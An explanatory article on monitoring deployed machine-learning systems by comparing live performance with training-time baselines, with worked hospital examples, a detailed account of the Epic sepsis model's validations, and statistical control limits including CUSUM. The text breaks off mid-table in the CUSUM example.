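# Monitoring AI Systems by Comparing Live Performance with Training-Time Baselines

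## What does it mean to check a live AI system against its training-time results?

Comparing live performance with a baseline is a way to check the quality of an AI system in use. Before release, developers test the system on cases whose correct answers they know and keep the results as the baseline. After release, operators measure its live performance, meaning how well it does on the cases it now receives, and compare this with the baseline. A drop below the baseline, called performance degradation, may mean that the world no longer matches the data the system learned from, that something in the software has broken, or that someone has attacked the system. A run of hard cases can also lower the score when nothing is wrong.

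Operators need the comparison because an AI system can fail without any outward sign. A conventional program tends to crash or print an error when it breaks. But a machine-learning system may stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

### Data, correct answers and scores

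Many of these systems come out of supervised learning. Developers give a model a large number of inputs together with the correct output for each, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its own outputs come close. The correct output for a case is its ground truth, or label. Developers usually split their labelled cases into three parts. They fit the model on the training data. They use the validation data to choose among versions of the model and to fix settings, such as the level of risk at which it gives a warning. The test data they hold back until the end, because a model can partly memorise the cases it learned from, and because developers who pick the best of twenty versions on the validation data pick up some luck along with the skill. The test data then give a fair estimate of performance on new cases, provided the new cases are of the same kind. (Medical writers often use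 "validation" for measuring a finished model on patients it has not seen, which is what machine learning calls testing.)

A hypothetical hospital model predicts which patients will deteriorate. The hospital validated it, in the medical sense, on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 deteriorated.

| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 800 true positives | 450 false positives |
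| Model gave no warning | 200 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model warned about (800 of 1,000, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it did not warn about (8,550 of 9,000, or 95%). Precision is the share of warnings that were correct (800 of 1,250, or 64%), so a nurse who responds to a warning finds a false alarm 36% of the time. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly (9,350 of 10,000, or 93.5%).

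Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to quote, but it is a poor one to monitor when the condition is rare. A model that never warned anyone would be 90% accurate on these patients. If the hospital model's sensitivity dropped from 80% to 60%, it would miss another 200 deteriorating patients, but its accuracy would fall by only two points, to 91.5%.

The model gives each patient a risk score, and all four numbers depend on the threshold the hospital has chosen, above which staff get a warning. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorating patients but raise more false alarms. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the scores without using a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives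 1. The table's counts describe only one threshold, so they are not enough to calculate the AUC. AUC can also miss some faults. If a fault halved every patient's score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but fewer patients would cross the threshold and sensitivity would fall.

### Scoring live cases and re-running a frozen test set

The hospital can check its model in two ways. It can wait to learn which of this month's patients deteriorated, then fill in the same four cells for these live cases. Or it can keep the records of the original 10,000 patients as a frozen test set and run them through the deployed system again, much as a shopkeeper checks the scales each morning with a known one-kilogram weight.

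If nobody has changed the model and it contains no randomness, the frozen patients must come out as exactly 800, 200, 450 and 8,550 again. Even one patient in a different cell is evidence that something has changed, such as the model file, the code that prepares the inputs or a software library. Systems with built-in randomness, including many language models, vary from run to run, so the comparison needs some tolerance. The hospital already has the ground truth for these patients, so it does not have to wait for outcomes. But because the frozen patients never change, the result stays at 80% even if the hospital opens a cardiac ward or its doctors start to treat low blood pressure differently.

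Scoring live cases can detect such changes because it measures the system in use. It takes more work, because somebody has to find out what happened to each patient. Ground truth may not be available for days, and for other systems it may never be available. The score is also harder to interpret, since a more difficult mix of patients can lower it by the same amount as a damaged model.

Used together, the checks help narrow down the cause of a change in performance. Suppose live sensitivity falls to 70%. If the frozen result has also changed, the hospital should check the software first. If it hasn't, the hospital should look at its patients, its medical practice and its data feed. The data feed is a possible cause because stored cases often enter a system at a later stage than live ones. If a bedside monitor starts sending blood pressure in the wrong unit, for example, the error corrupts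 the live cases but not the frozen ones.

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, distinguish monitoring, which runs continuously on live data, from testing, which usually happens under controlled conditions at set points before deployment. A frozen test set makes this distinction less clear because it is a test that continues after release. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, regard monitoring in general as an extension of testing.

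### What can change after release

Data drift is a change in P(X), the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicted how likely patients were to be admitted to hospital, based on their condition when they reached the emergency department. Its inputs included breathing rate and means of arrival. COVID-19 changed both, and the model's performance dropped.

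Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X). After such a change, a patient this year has a different prognosis from a patient with an identical record last year. Feng and colleagues describe a model that forecasts blood pressure partly from medication history. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for managing low blood pressure, the same medication history no longer predicts the same future blood pressure.

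Prevalence is the share of cases in which the condition is present, so a change in prevalence is a change in P(Y). Suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients deteriorate instead of 10%, and the model still catches 80% of them and gives no warning for 95% of the others. Among 10,000 patients, it now gives 400 correct warnings and 475 false ones. Precision falls from 64% to about 46% and accuracy rises to 94.25%, although the model distinguishes patients who deteriorate from those who don't exactly as well as before.

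These changes overlap. Prevalence cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) also changes, because P(Y) is P(Y | X) averaged over the inputs. The changes also tend to occur together. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) used radiology reports from 2017 for training and reports from 2018 to 2022 for testing. Patient age, fracture prevalence, report length and vocabulary all differed between the two periods. The terminology is also unsettled. Leest and colleagues use "data drift" as a broad term that includes concept drift, while the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues uses it only for changes in the inputs. The narrower sense is more useful for finding a remedy.

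None of these changes is a failure by itself. Leest and colleagues, drawing on reports from practitioners, stress that some shifts do no harm and that some failures come with no detectable shift. That is the main reason to measure performance where ground truth allows it, rather than only monitoring the data.

### From telephone equipment to hospital wards

The practice of judging a running process by its own record is about a century old. Around 1920, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the telephone equipment maker Western Electric found that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct each deviation could make its output more variable. The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart to work out which deviations called for action. In 1924 he devised the control chart, which shows measurements in order of time, with a centre line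 for the average and a limit on either side. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) called a phenomenon controlled when past experience can be used to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. He attributed variation within the limits to chance and variation beyond them to a cause worth finding. Feng and colleagues apply this scheme to hospital AI. A blood-pressure forecast will always have some error, which they accept as long as it matches the manufacturer's specification, for instance within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. An unexpected drop in performance suggests that something in the hospital has changed. They caution that factories had much more uniform data and finer control over how they collected it.

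### How often does performance degrade?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated this comparison using 32 datasets with several years of dated records (two on weather in Basel, four on delays before examinations at outpatient facilities, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on closing stock prices). They applied four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) to each dataset, giving 128 dataset-model pairs. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days after t₀, with dT also chosen at random.

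All the models predicted a number and not a category, so the measure was mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth. The baseline was the error on a test set from the time of training, and the result was a ratio:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as it did at the start, and a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled.

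Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed stable for a long time and then failed. On the same weather data, a ridge regression stayed accurate throughout, while a neural network performed well for the first year and then began to fail. In other pairs, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between the better and worse runs widened, which an operator watching only the average would miss.

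Vela and colleagues conclude from such cases that model ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not entirely explain it. It is easy to read too much into this conclusion, because the expected error of an unchanged model depends only on the distribution of inputs and correct answers, and cannot grow if that distribution stays the same. The weather example does show that two models can differ greatly in their sensitivity to the same mild drift, so an operator cannot tell from the data alone which of them is failing.

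The 91% figure is also not a rate for deployed systems in general. Vela and colleagues chose the datasets by hand, and 26 of the 32 concern airports or stocks. The model-dataset pairs are far from independent, since four models share each dataset and stocks tend to rise and fall together. Every model forecast a number from dated records; none classified images or wrote text. Nobody repaired or retrained a model partway through a simulation, as an operator might. The researchers kept only pairs that predicted well at the start and only data without abrupt jumps, and it is hard to say whether those choices raised or lowered the figure. They also state no cut-off for how large a rise in error counts as degradation, so the 91% may include pairs whose error rose only slightly as well as pairs whose error exploded. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI in pathology, warns against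 taking the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and treats degradation as a risk, not a certainty.

Some tools maintain their performance after deployment. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023) tracked a model that predicts blood-culture results across 3,035 emergency department visits. The monthly averages of AUC and two other metrics stayed within their control limits, even though the patient population changed, with the share admitted to the hospital falling below its own control limit. Monthly figures from so few visits could hide a small decline in performance.

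### The steps of the method

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The baseline method follows nearly the same course, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends the comparison in its guidance on AI risk. Evidence that the full sequence works is thinner than its wide use suggests. Of the 78 sources in the review that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. In the invented hospital the steps would run like this:

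1. Record. Before release the hospital stores the four counts and not just the percentages, together with the warning threshold, the version of the model, the definition of deterioration, and the dates and wards that the patients came from. It stores the frozen test set too.
2. Collect. It logs the inputs and the model's output for every live patient, and adds the ground truth once the outcome is clear.
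3. Compare. At fixed intervals it computes the same metrics in the same way, on the live cases and on the frozen ones. The radiology department in *State of the AI* (2026) checks every day that its algorithms are running, and every week looks at use, failures and data drift, partly with control charts.
4. Alarm. When a metric passes its control limit, the value beyond which the hospital has decided to react, a named person receives a notice.
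5. Investigate. Staff look for the cause before they touch the model. Software helps less from here on: the 2026 review found detection and notification largely automated, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. Feng and colleagues expect the work to take the model's developers, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians together.
6. Act. The remedy depends on the cause. The hospital may repair a data feed, restore an earlier version, retrain the model or suspend it. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option that follows an investigation, not an automatic response to every shift. If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital may leave the model as it is and tell the nurses to expect more false alarms.

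## Which recorded result should serve as the baseline?

On the day of release, the best available baseline is usually the score on an untouched test set, provided the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. A score measured on the live data feed at the site of use is better and should replace it once enough cases have come in. Training and validation scores make poor baselines because they tend to be higher than the system can achieve in use. If an operator used one of them, the system would seem to degrade on the first day even though nothing had changed.

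| Recorded result | What it is good for | Why live performance may differ from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Checking that training worked | The model has already seen these cases and their answers |
| Validation score | Choosing a version and a warning threshold | Developers picked the winner on these same cases |
| Untouched test score | A fair estimate for cases of the same kind | The site, the period and the data feed may all differ |
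| Test on later data | Measuring the effect of elapsed time | The cases usually come from stored records, not the live feed |
| Test at the site of use | Reflecting local patients and practice | There may be few cases, and the records may still be historical |
| First weeks of live operation | Measuring the whole working system | A fault may be present from the start, and staff may already be acting on the warnings |

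### Why development scores can be too high

When a model memorises its training cases, developers call it overfitting. In the extreme case, a program that only stored each training patient's record and outcome would be 100% accurate on those patients but useless for new ones.

When developers pick the best of twenty versions of a model, luck can raise its validation score by several points. Suppose each version of the hospital's model has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the validation data include 400 deteriorating patients. Luck alone would spread the measured sensitivities around 80%, with a standard deviation of two points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of them would score nearly 84% on average. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. The developers would choose the top-scoring version, but its sensitivity on new patients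 would be 80%. If the hospital used 84% as its baseline, it would look for the cause of a four-point drop even though the model had not got worse.

Leakage is harder to deal with, because it can also raise the score on an untouched test set. It occurs when the data contain information that the model won't have when it makes a real prediction. For example, a model's inputs might include prescriptions for an emergency drug. A finished patient record includes the prescription even if the doctor wrote it an hour after the patient began to deteriorate, so the model appears to predict deterioration very well in the training, validation and test data. On the ward, the doctor hasn't yet written the prescription when a warning would help. To prevent leakage, developers have to reconstruct each test record as it stood at the time of the prediction. They also need to keep all of a patient's stays in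 the same part of the data, or the model may do well on test patients partly because it was trained on their other stays.

### A rebuilt test can give a lower score

A test score depends on how the test cases were selected, and even small differences in selection can change it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. When they tested classifiers from a decade of research, accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

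To find the cause, they split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the error on the original test set and L_S′ is the error on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the errors the model would make on unlimited images selected the old way and the new way. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, grows when researchers tune their models on the test set. The second, the distribution gap, measures how much harder the new kind of image is. The third is sampling error, which is about one point with 10,000 images, far too small to explain the drop.

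The later models lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though researchers had had more chances to fit them to the old ones. If tuning had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most. Each additional point of accuracy on the original ImageNet set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

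Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to the copying procedure. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed what its label said, but they estimated it from only about ten annotators per image. With so few, a doubtful image will sometimes get every vote by luck. The pool of candidate images probably held more doubtful ones than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs, so more of them ended up in the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators look at each image, average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

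The drop was measured on image classifiers from the 2010s, so its size is weak evidence about current systems, but the same mechanism could easily affect monitoring. If the hospital's test set included only patients whose outcome two doctors agreed on, while a single clerk labels the live cases, the live cases will include more doubtful ones and the score will fall. The stable ranking also suggests that comparing two models on the same cases is more dependable than comparing one model's scores on two sets of cases.

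### Later data and local data

A test on later data is closer to real use, since developers always train on the past, but it can still miss a change in how the data reach the model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, 2021) tested a model that predicts infections patients acquire in healthcare. It compared validation on stored records from 2019–2020 with twelve months of live use in 2020–2021, covering 26,864 hospital encounters. The live AUC was 0.767, slightly below the earlier result. Most of the gap came from infrastructure shift (changes in how the hospital accesses, extracts and transforms the data) rather than temporal shift (changes in patients and clinical workflows). This was a small drop in one model, but it shows that a model can score lower on live data than on stored records from the year before.

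A silent trial deals with this problem by connecting the model to the hospital's live feed and storing its scores without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, with 198,494 encounters over nearly six months. A silent trial also prevents the model's warnings from affecting patient outcomes. Once nurses respond to warnings, they may prevent some of the deterioration the model predicted, and a useful warning then counts as a false positive.

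### Which metrics can be compared across populations?

Even a baseline from the right hospital can mislead if prevalence has changed. A fall from 10% to 2%, with sensitivity and specificity constant, has a much larger effect than the earlier example's fall to 5%:

| Per 10,000 patients | Baseline, 10% prevalence | Live, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 800 | 160 |
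| False warnings | 450 | 490 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 64% | 24.6% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of a model that never warns | 90% | 98% |

The nurses would find that three out of four warnings are now false and might well conclude that the model had broken. But the manager would see a small improvement on the accuracy chart.

The formulas show why the two metrics move in opposite directions:

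precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

accuracy = (sensitivity − specificity) × prevalence + specificity

As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains, accuracy rises as prevalence falls whenever specificity is higher than sensitivity, as it is here.

The hospital can use the first formula to adjust its baseline. At 2% prevalence it should expect a precision of about 25%, so a live figure of 25% is no cause for concern. A live figure of 18% would be concerning because, if sensitivity were still 80%, specificity would have dropped to about 92.6%. The baselines for negative predictive value (the share of unwarned patients who do not deteriorate) and the number of warnings per 100 patients also need to be adjusted for prevalence.

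Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are better suited to comparisons between populations because their definitions don't include prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity can still vary with prevalence, though, so treating them as stable "for all intents and purposes", as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does, is too strong an assumption for monitoring. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an examination of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about one in three of which showed a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. If the hospital's model followed that pattern, the drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% would raise its specificity by 0.8 to 4 percentage points.

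The usual reason is that the mix of easy and hard cases changes along with the prevalence. In the trial by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.92 among patients whom the emergency department sent home, 0.75 among those it admitted, and 0.89 for all patients together. If another clinic took over many of the mild cases, the overall AUC would probably fall even if the model did as well as before within each group. Comparing each group with its own baseline avoids that false alarm.

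### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and doctors find it hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

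Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their retrospective study covered 27,697 adults across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with a composite of federal surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

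At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 septic patients (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the model's specificity as 83% and its precision as 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, but eight fits the published counts.) That figure rose to 109 if staff responded to every alert to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all septic patients.

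Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had left out the tuning that should come before real use. It also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The threshold objection is fair regarding the alert burden, but it cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on any single threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed at least as many septic patients.

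The labels explain more of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The hospital, period, outcome and timing all differed between the two measurements, so the gap does not show that the model had degraded. A hospital that used Epic's figures as its baseline would have had an alarm on the first day.

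Much of the gap in precision between two evaluations can come from prevalence. An earlier evaluation, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had an Epic employee among its authors and covered 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals in Colorado. It reported an AUC of 0.73, a sensitivity of 66% and a precision of 44%, compared with a precision of 12% at Michigan. Measured by billing codes, 18% of the Colorado hospitalisations involved sepsis. These figures imply a specificity of about 81%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at Michigan's prevalence, precision would have been about 20%. Prevalence could therefore account for roughly 24 of the 32 percentage points between the two precision figures. Differences in the threshold, the patients and the definition of sepsis would have to account for the rest.

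Later work supported the suspicion about timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. With predictions from the whole stay included, the model gave septic patients higher scores than other patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the study counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, when it counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that inputs such as tests and treatments encoded the doctors' own suspicions. These scores came from live operation, so live results can overstate performance just as much as development results can if the hospital counts predictions that came too late to be useful.

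Results also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

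Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fit to their own historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured its performance from the day it went live at four health systems, over 227,091 encounters. This time the local AUCs, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, were close to Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. Restricting the test to predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the new version's AUC by only about 0.01 to 0.03. But Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis.

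Even with the better model, one site's baseline would not have worked at another. The University of Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 to reach a sensitivity of 60%, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Precision at those thresholds was 13% and 25%, respectively. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every institution validate the model locally.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

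Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives two different recommendations on when to set a baseline. *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation* recommends setting it during training and validation. *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting initial production data over a representative period, because actual performance may differ from the release criteria, but it also allows a baseline from training or validation data. The hospital can follow both recommendations by keeping both baselines. Comparing live performance with the test score shows whether the installed model performs as promised, and the early live score shows what is normal on these wards.

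Before using the early live score as a baseline, the hospital should compare it with the test score, adjusting for prevalence and patient mix, and explain any gap that remains. If the blood-pressure feed was faulty from the first day, a baseline from those weeks would make the fault look normal. Staff behaviour can also distort the score. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that alerts may have made the model look more accurate by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates had stayed in line with earlier years.

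A fixed baseline stays the same until somebody changes it, while a rolling baseline is updated as new data comes in. For instance, each month might be compared with the average of the three months before it. A rolling baseline adapts to lasting, harmless changes, such as a new ward, and still shows a sudden break, but it is poor at detecting slow decline. If sensitivity falls by half a point a month, each month is only one point below the previous three-month average, yet after two years sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 68%. An attacker can avoid detection in the same way by making changes slowly enough. The hospital could use a rolling baseline to catch sudden faults, but it also needs a fixed one to see how far performance has moved from the level it originally approved.

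### Setting a new baseline after an update

An update normally calls for a new baseline, even when the new model is better. Suppose the new version has a sensitivity of 84% on the frozen test set, compared with 80% for the old one. If the hospital kept 80% as its baseline, the new model could lose four percentage points without falling below it.

Before switching to the new version, the hospital should run both versions on the frozen test set and on the same recent live cases, so that it doesn't mistake a change in patients for a change in the model. It also has to make sure that nobody used the test cases to train the new version. If someone did, the hospital needs a new test set.

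Small losses can add up over repeated updates. Suppose the hospital accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less sensitive than the version it replaces. Ten updates could then lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%, even though each one passed. Drug and device researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several rules for approving updates and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under rules with no guaranteed limit on errors. Two rules that did control the error rate limited bio-creep without blocking many good updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that such guarantees can fail when the data change over time. A simple precaution is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the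 original approved version, and to keep the old baselines on file.

### What the baseline record should contain

A single number such as "AUC 0.85" is not enough for a fair comparison a year later. The record needs at least the following:

- **Data version.** Besides the dates and wards, the record should give the prevalence and every exclusion. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. That removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on the site. A hospital that left such patients out of its baseline but counted them in its live results would see a drop that came entirely from the counting.
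- **Metric definition.** The outcome, the time window and the unit of analysis can each change the result. For the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions of sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version in two Houston emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 41.5% over the whole stay. At Emory, the second version's AUC was 0.90 when researchers scored each stay once and 0.76 when they scored every prediction made during it.
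- **Decision threshold.** Besides the four counts at the threshold in use, counts at a few neighbouring thresholds are useful in case the hospital later changes it.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of cases and a confidence interval show how far the baseline itself could be off through sampling error.
- **Subgroup results.** The hospital needs separate results by ward, age group, sex and route of admission so that it can adjust for a changed patient mix. They also let it check whether one group is doing worse while the total holds steady.
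- **Software configuration.** Besides the versions of the model and the software libraries, this covers the mapping from hospital records to model inputs and the treatment of missing values. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the model read a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air. A different rule could change some patients' scores without any change to the model.

Before release, someone who didn't build the model should try to reproduce the baseline from the record and the stored cases. If they can't get the same counts, the hospital learns that its record has a gap while the people who can fill it are still around.

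## How large must a fall be before it counts as evidence?

An unchanged model won't score exactly 93.5% every month, because some months bring more patients with difficult cases by chance. A control limit too close to the baseline wears staff out with false alarms, while one too far away lets a damaged model run unnoticed for months.

### A control limit for accuracy

Call the cases that the hospital scores together a window. Each case counts as 1 if the model classified it correctly and 0 if it did not. If the model is right with probability p and the cases are independent, each of these values has variance p(1 − p), and their average over n cases has the standard error

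SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.935 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.10 percentage points. Control charts conventionally put the limit three standard errors from the centre line (the "three-sigma" limit), which here is 93.5 − 3 × 1.10, or about 90.2%. An unchanged model's score roughly follows a normal distribution, so it falls below this limit in about 0.135% of windows, or one in 740.

Now suppose the model's true accuracy has fallen to 91.5%, as it does when sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The scores scatter around 91.5% with a standard error of 1.25 points, and the limit lies about one standard error below their centre. Only about 15% of windows cross it. Larger windows do much better:

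| Cases per window | Limit if the baseline is exact | Chance of catching a fall to 91.5% | Limit if the baseline comes from 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90.2% | 15% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 91.2% | 35% | 91.0% |
| 2,000 | 91.8% | 71% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 92.5% | 99% | 92.2% |

The hospital can also work backwards from the fall it wants to catch. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ in 80% of windows, it needs

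n = [(3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

cases per window, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. For a fall from 93.5% to 91.5%, that is about 2,400 cases. A fall half as large needs about four times as many.

The 15% figure makes small windows look worse than they are, because the hospital will check again next month. On average, the alarm comes after about seven windows, or 3,400 patients, which is before a 5,000-case window would have produced its first result. But the wait varies a lot, and after ten small windows, which also cover 5,000 patients, there is still a 20% chance that none has crossed the limit.

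Choosing a better metric can help more than waiting for more patients. Among 500 patients about 50 deteriorate, so the standard error of sensitivity is 5.7 points and the three-sigma limit is 63%. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, about two-thirds of windows cross that limit, compared with 15% for accuracy on the same patients. Accuracy is slow to react because the 450 patients who did not deteriorate add noise but carry no information about this fault. (With only 50 cases the normal curve fits less well, and the exact chance of a false alarm is one in 400, not one in 740.)

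### The baseline has its own error

The 93.5% is itself an estimate from a limited number of patients. If the baseline comes from m cases, the standard error of the difference between it and a live score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

The hospital measured its baseline on 10,000 patients, and the uncertainty in that baseline barely affects the limit for windows of 500. For windows of 5,000, it lowers the limit from 92.5% to 92.2% and the chance of catching a two-point fall from 99% to about 94%. If the baseline came from only 1,000 cases, the limit could not rise above 91.2% even with unlimited live data, so a fall to 91.5% would usually go unnoticed.

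Unlike ordinary noise, baseline error does not average out. If the recorded baseline is half a point too high by chance, every later window starts half a point closer to an alarm.

### How many false alarms will there be?

One false alarm in 740 windows sounds rare. For a single metric that the hospital checks once a month, it means one in about 60 years. But a hospital with several models, each with several metrics and patient groups, might easily check 100 metrics every day. If the metrics are independent and nothing is wrong, it should expect

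100 × 365 × 0.00135 ≈ 49

false alarms a year, and at least one on about 13% of days. If the metrics are correlated, the yearly average stays at 49 but the alarms arrive in clusters. A single odd day on one data feed could set off a dozen at once.

Moving the limit to four standard errors reduces the total to about one a year. The chance of catching the fall to 91.5% drops only from 99% to 94% with windows of 5,000 cases, but from 15% to 3% with windows of 500. The hospital might do better to check fewer metrics, or to require a second bad window before it calls anyone.

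### CUSUM: adding up small shortfalls

The three-sigma rule judges each window by itself. Five windows in a row at about 91.5% are much stronger evidence than one, yet none of them is below 90.2%. The British statistician E. S. Page dealt with this in 1954 by adding up the shortfalls. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, first expresses each window's shortfall in standard errors and then keeps a running total:

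z_t = (baseline − score_t) / SE

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The total, S_t, starts at zero. Each window's update subtracts the allowance k, so ordinary noise tends to bring the total back to zero, while a lasting fall pushes it up. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds h, which the documentation for JMP, a statistics package, calls the decision interval. SigmaXL, another statistics package, defaults to k = 0.5 and h = 5. Because k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly, an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error.

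With these settings, five disappointing windows of 500 patients would look like this:

| Window | Accuracy | Shortfall z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
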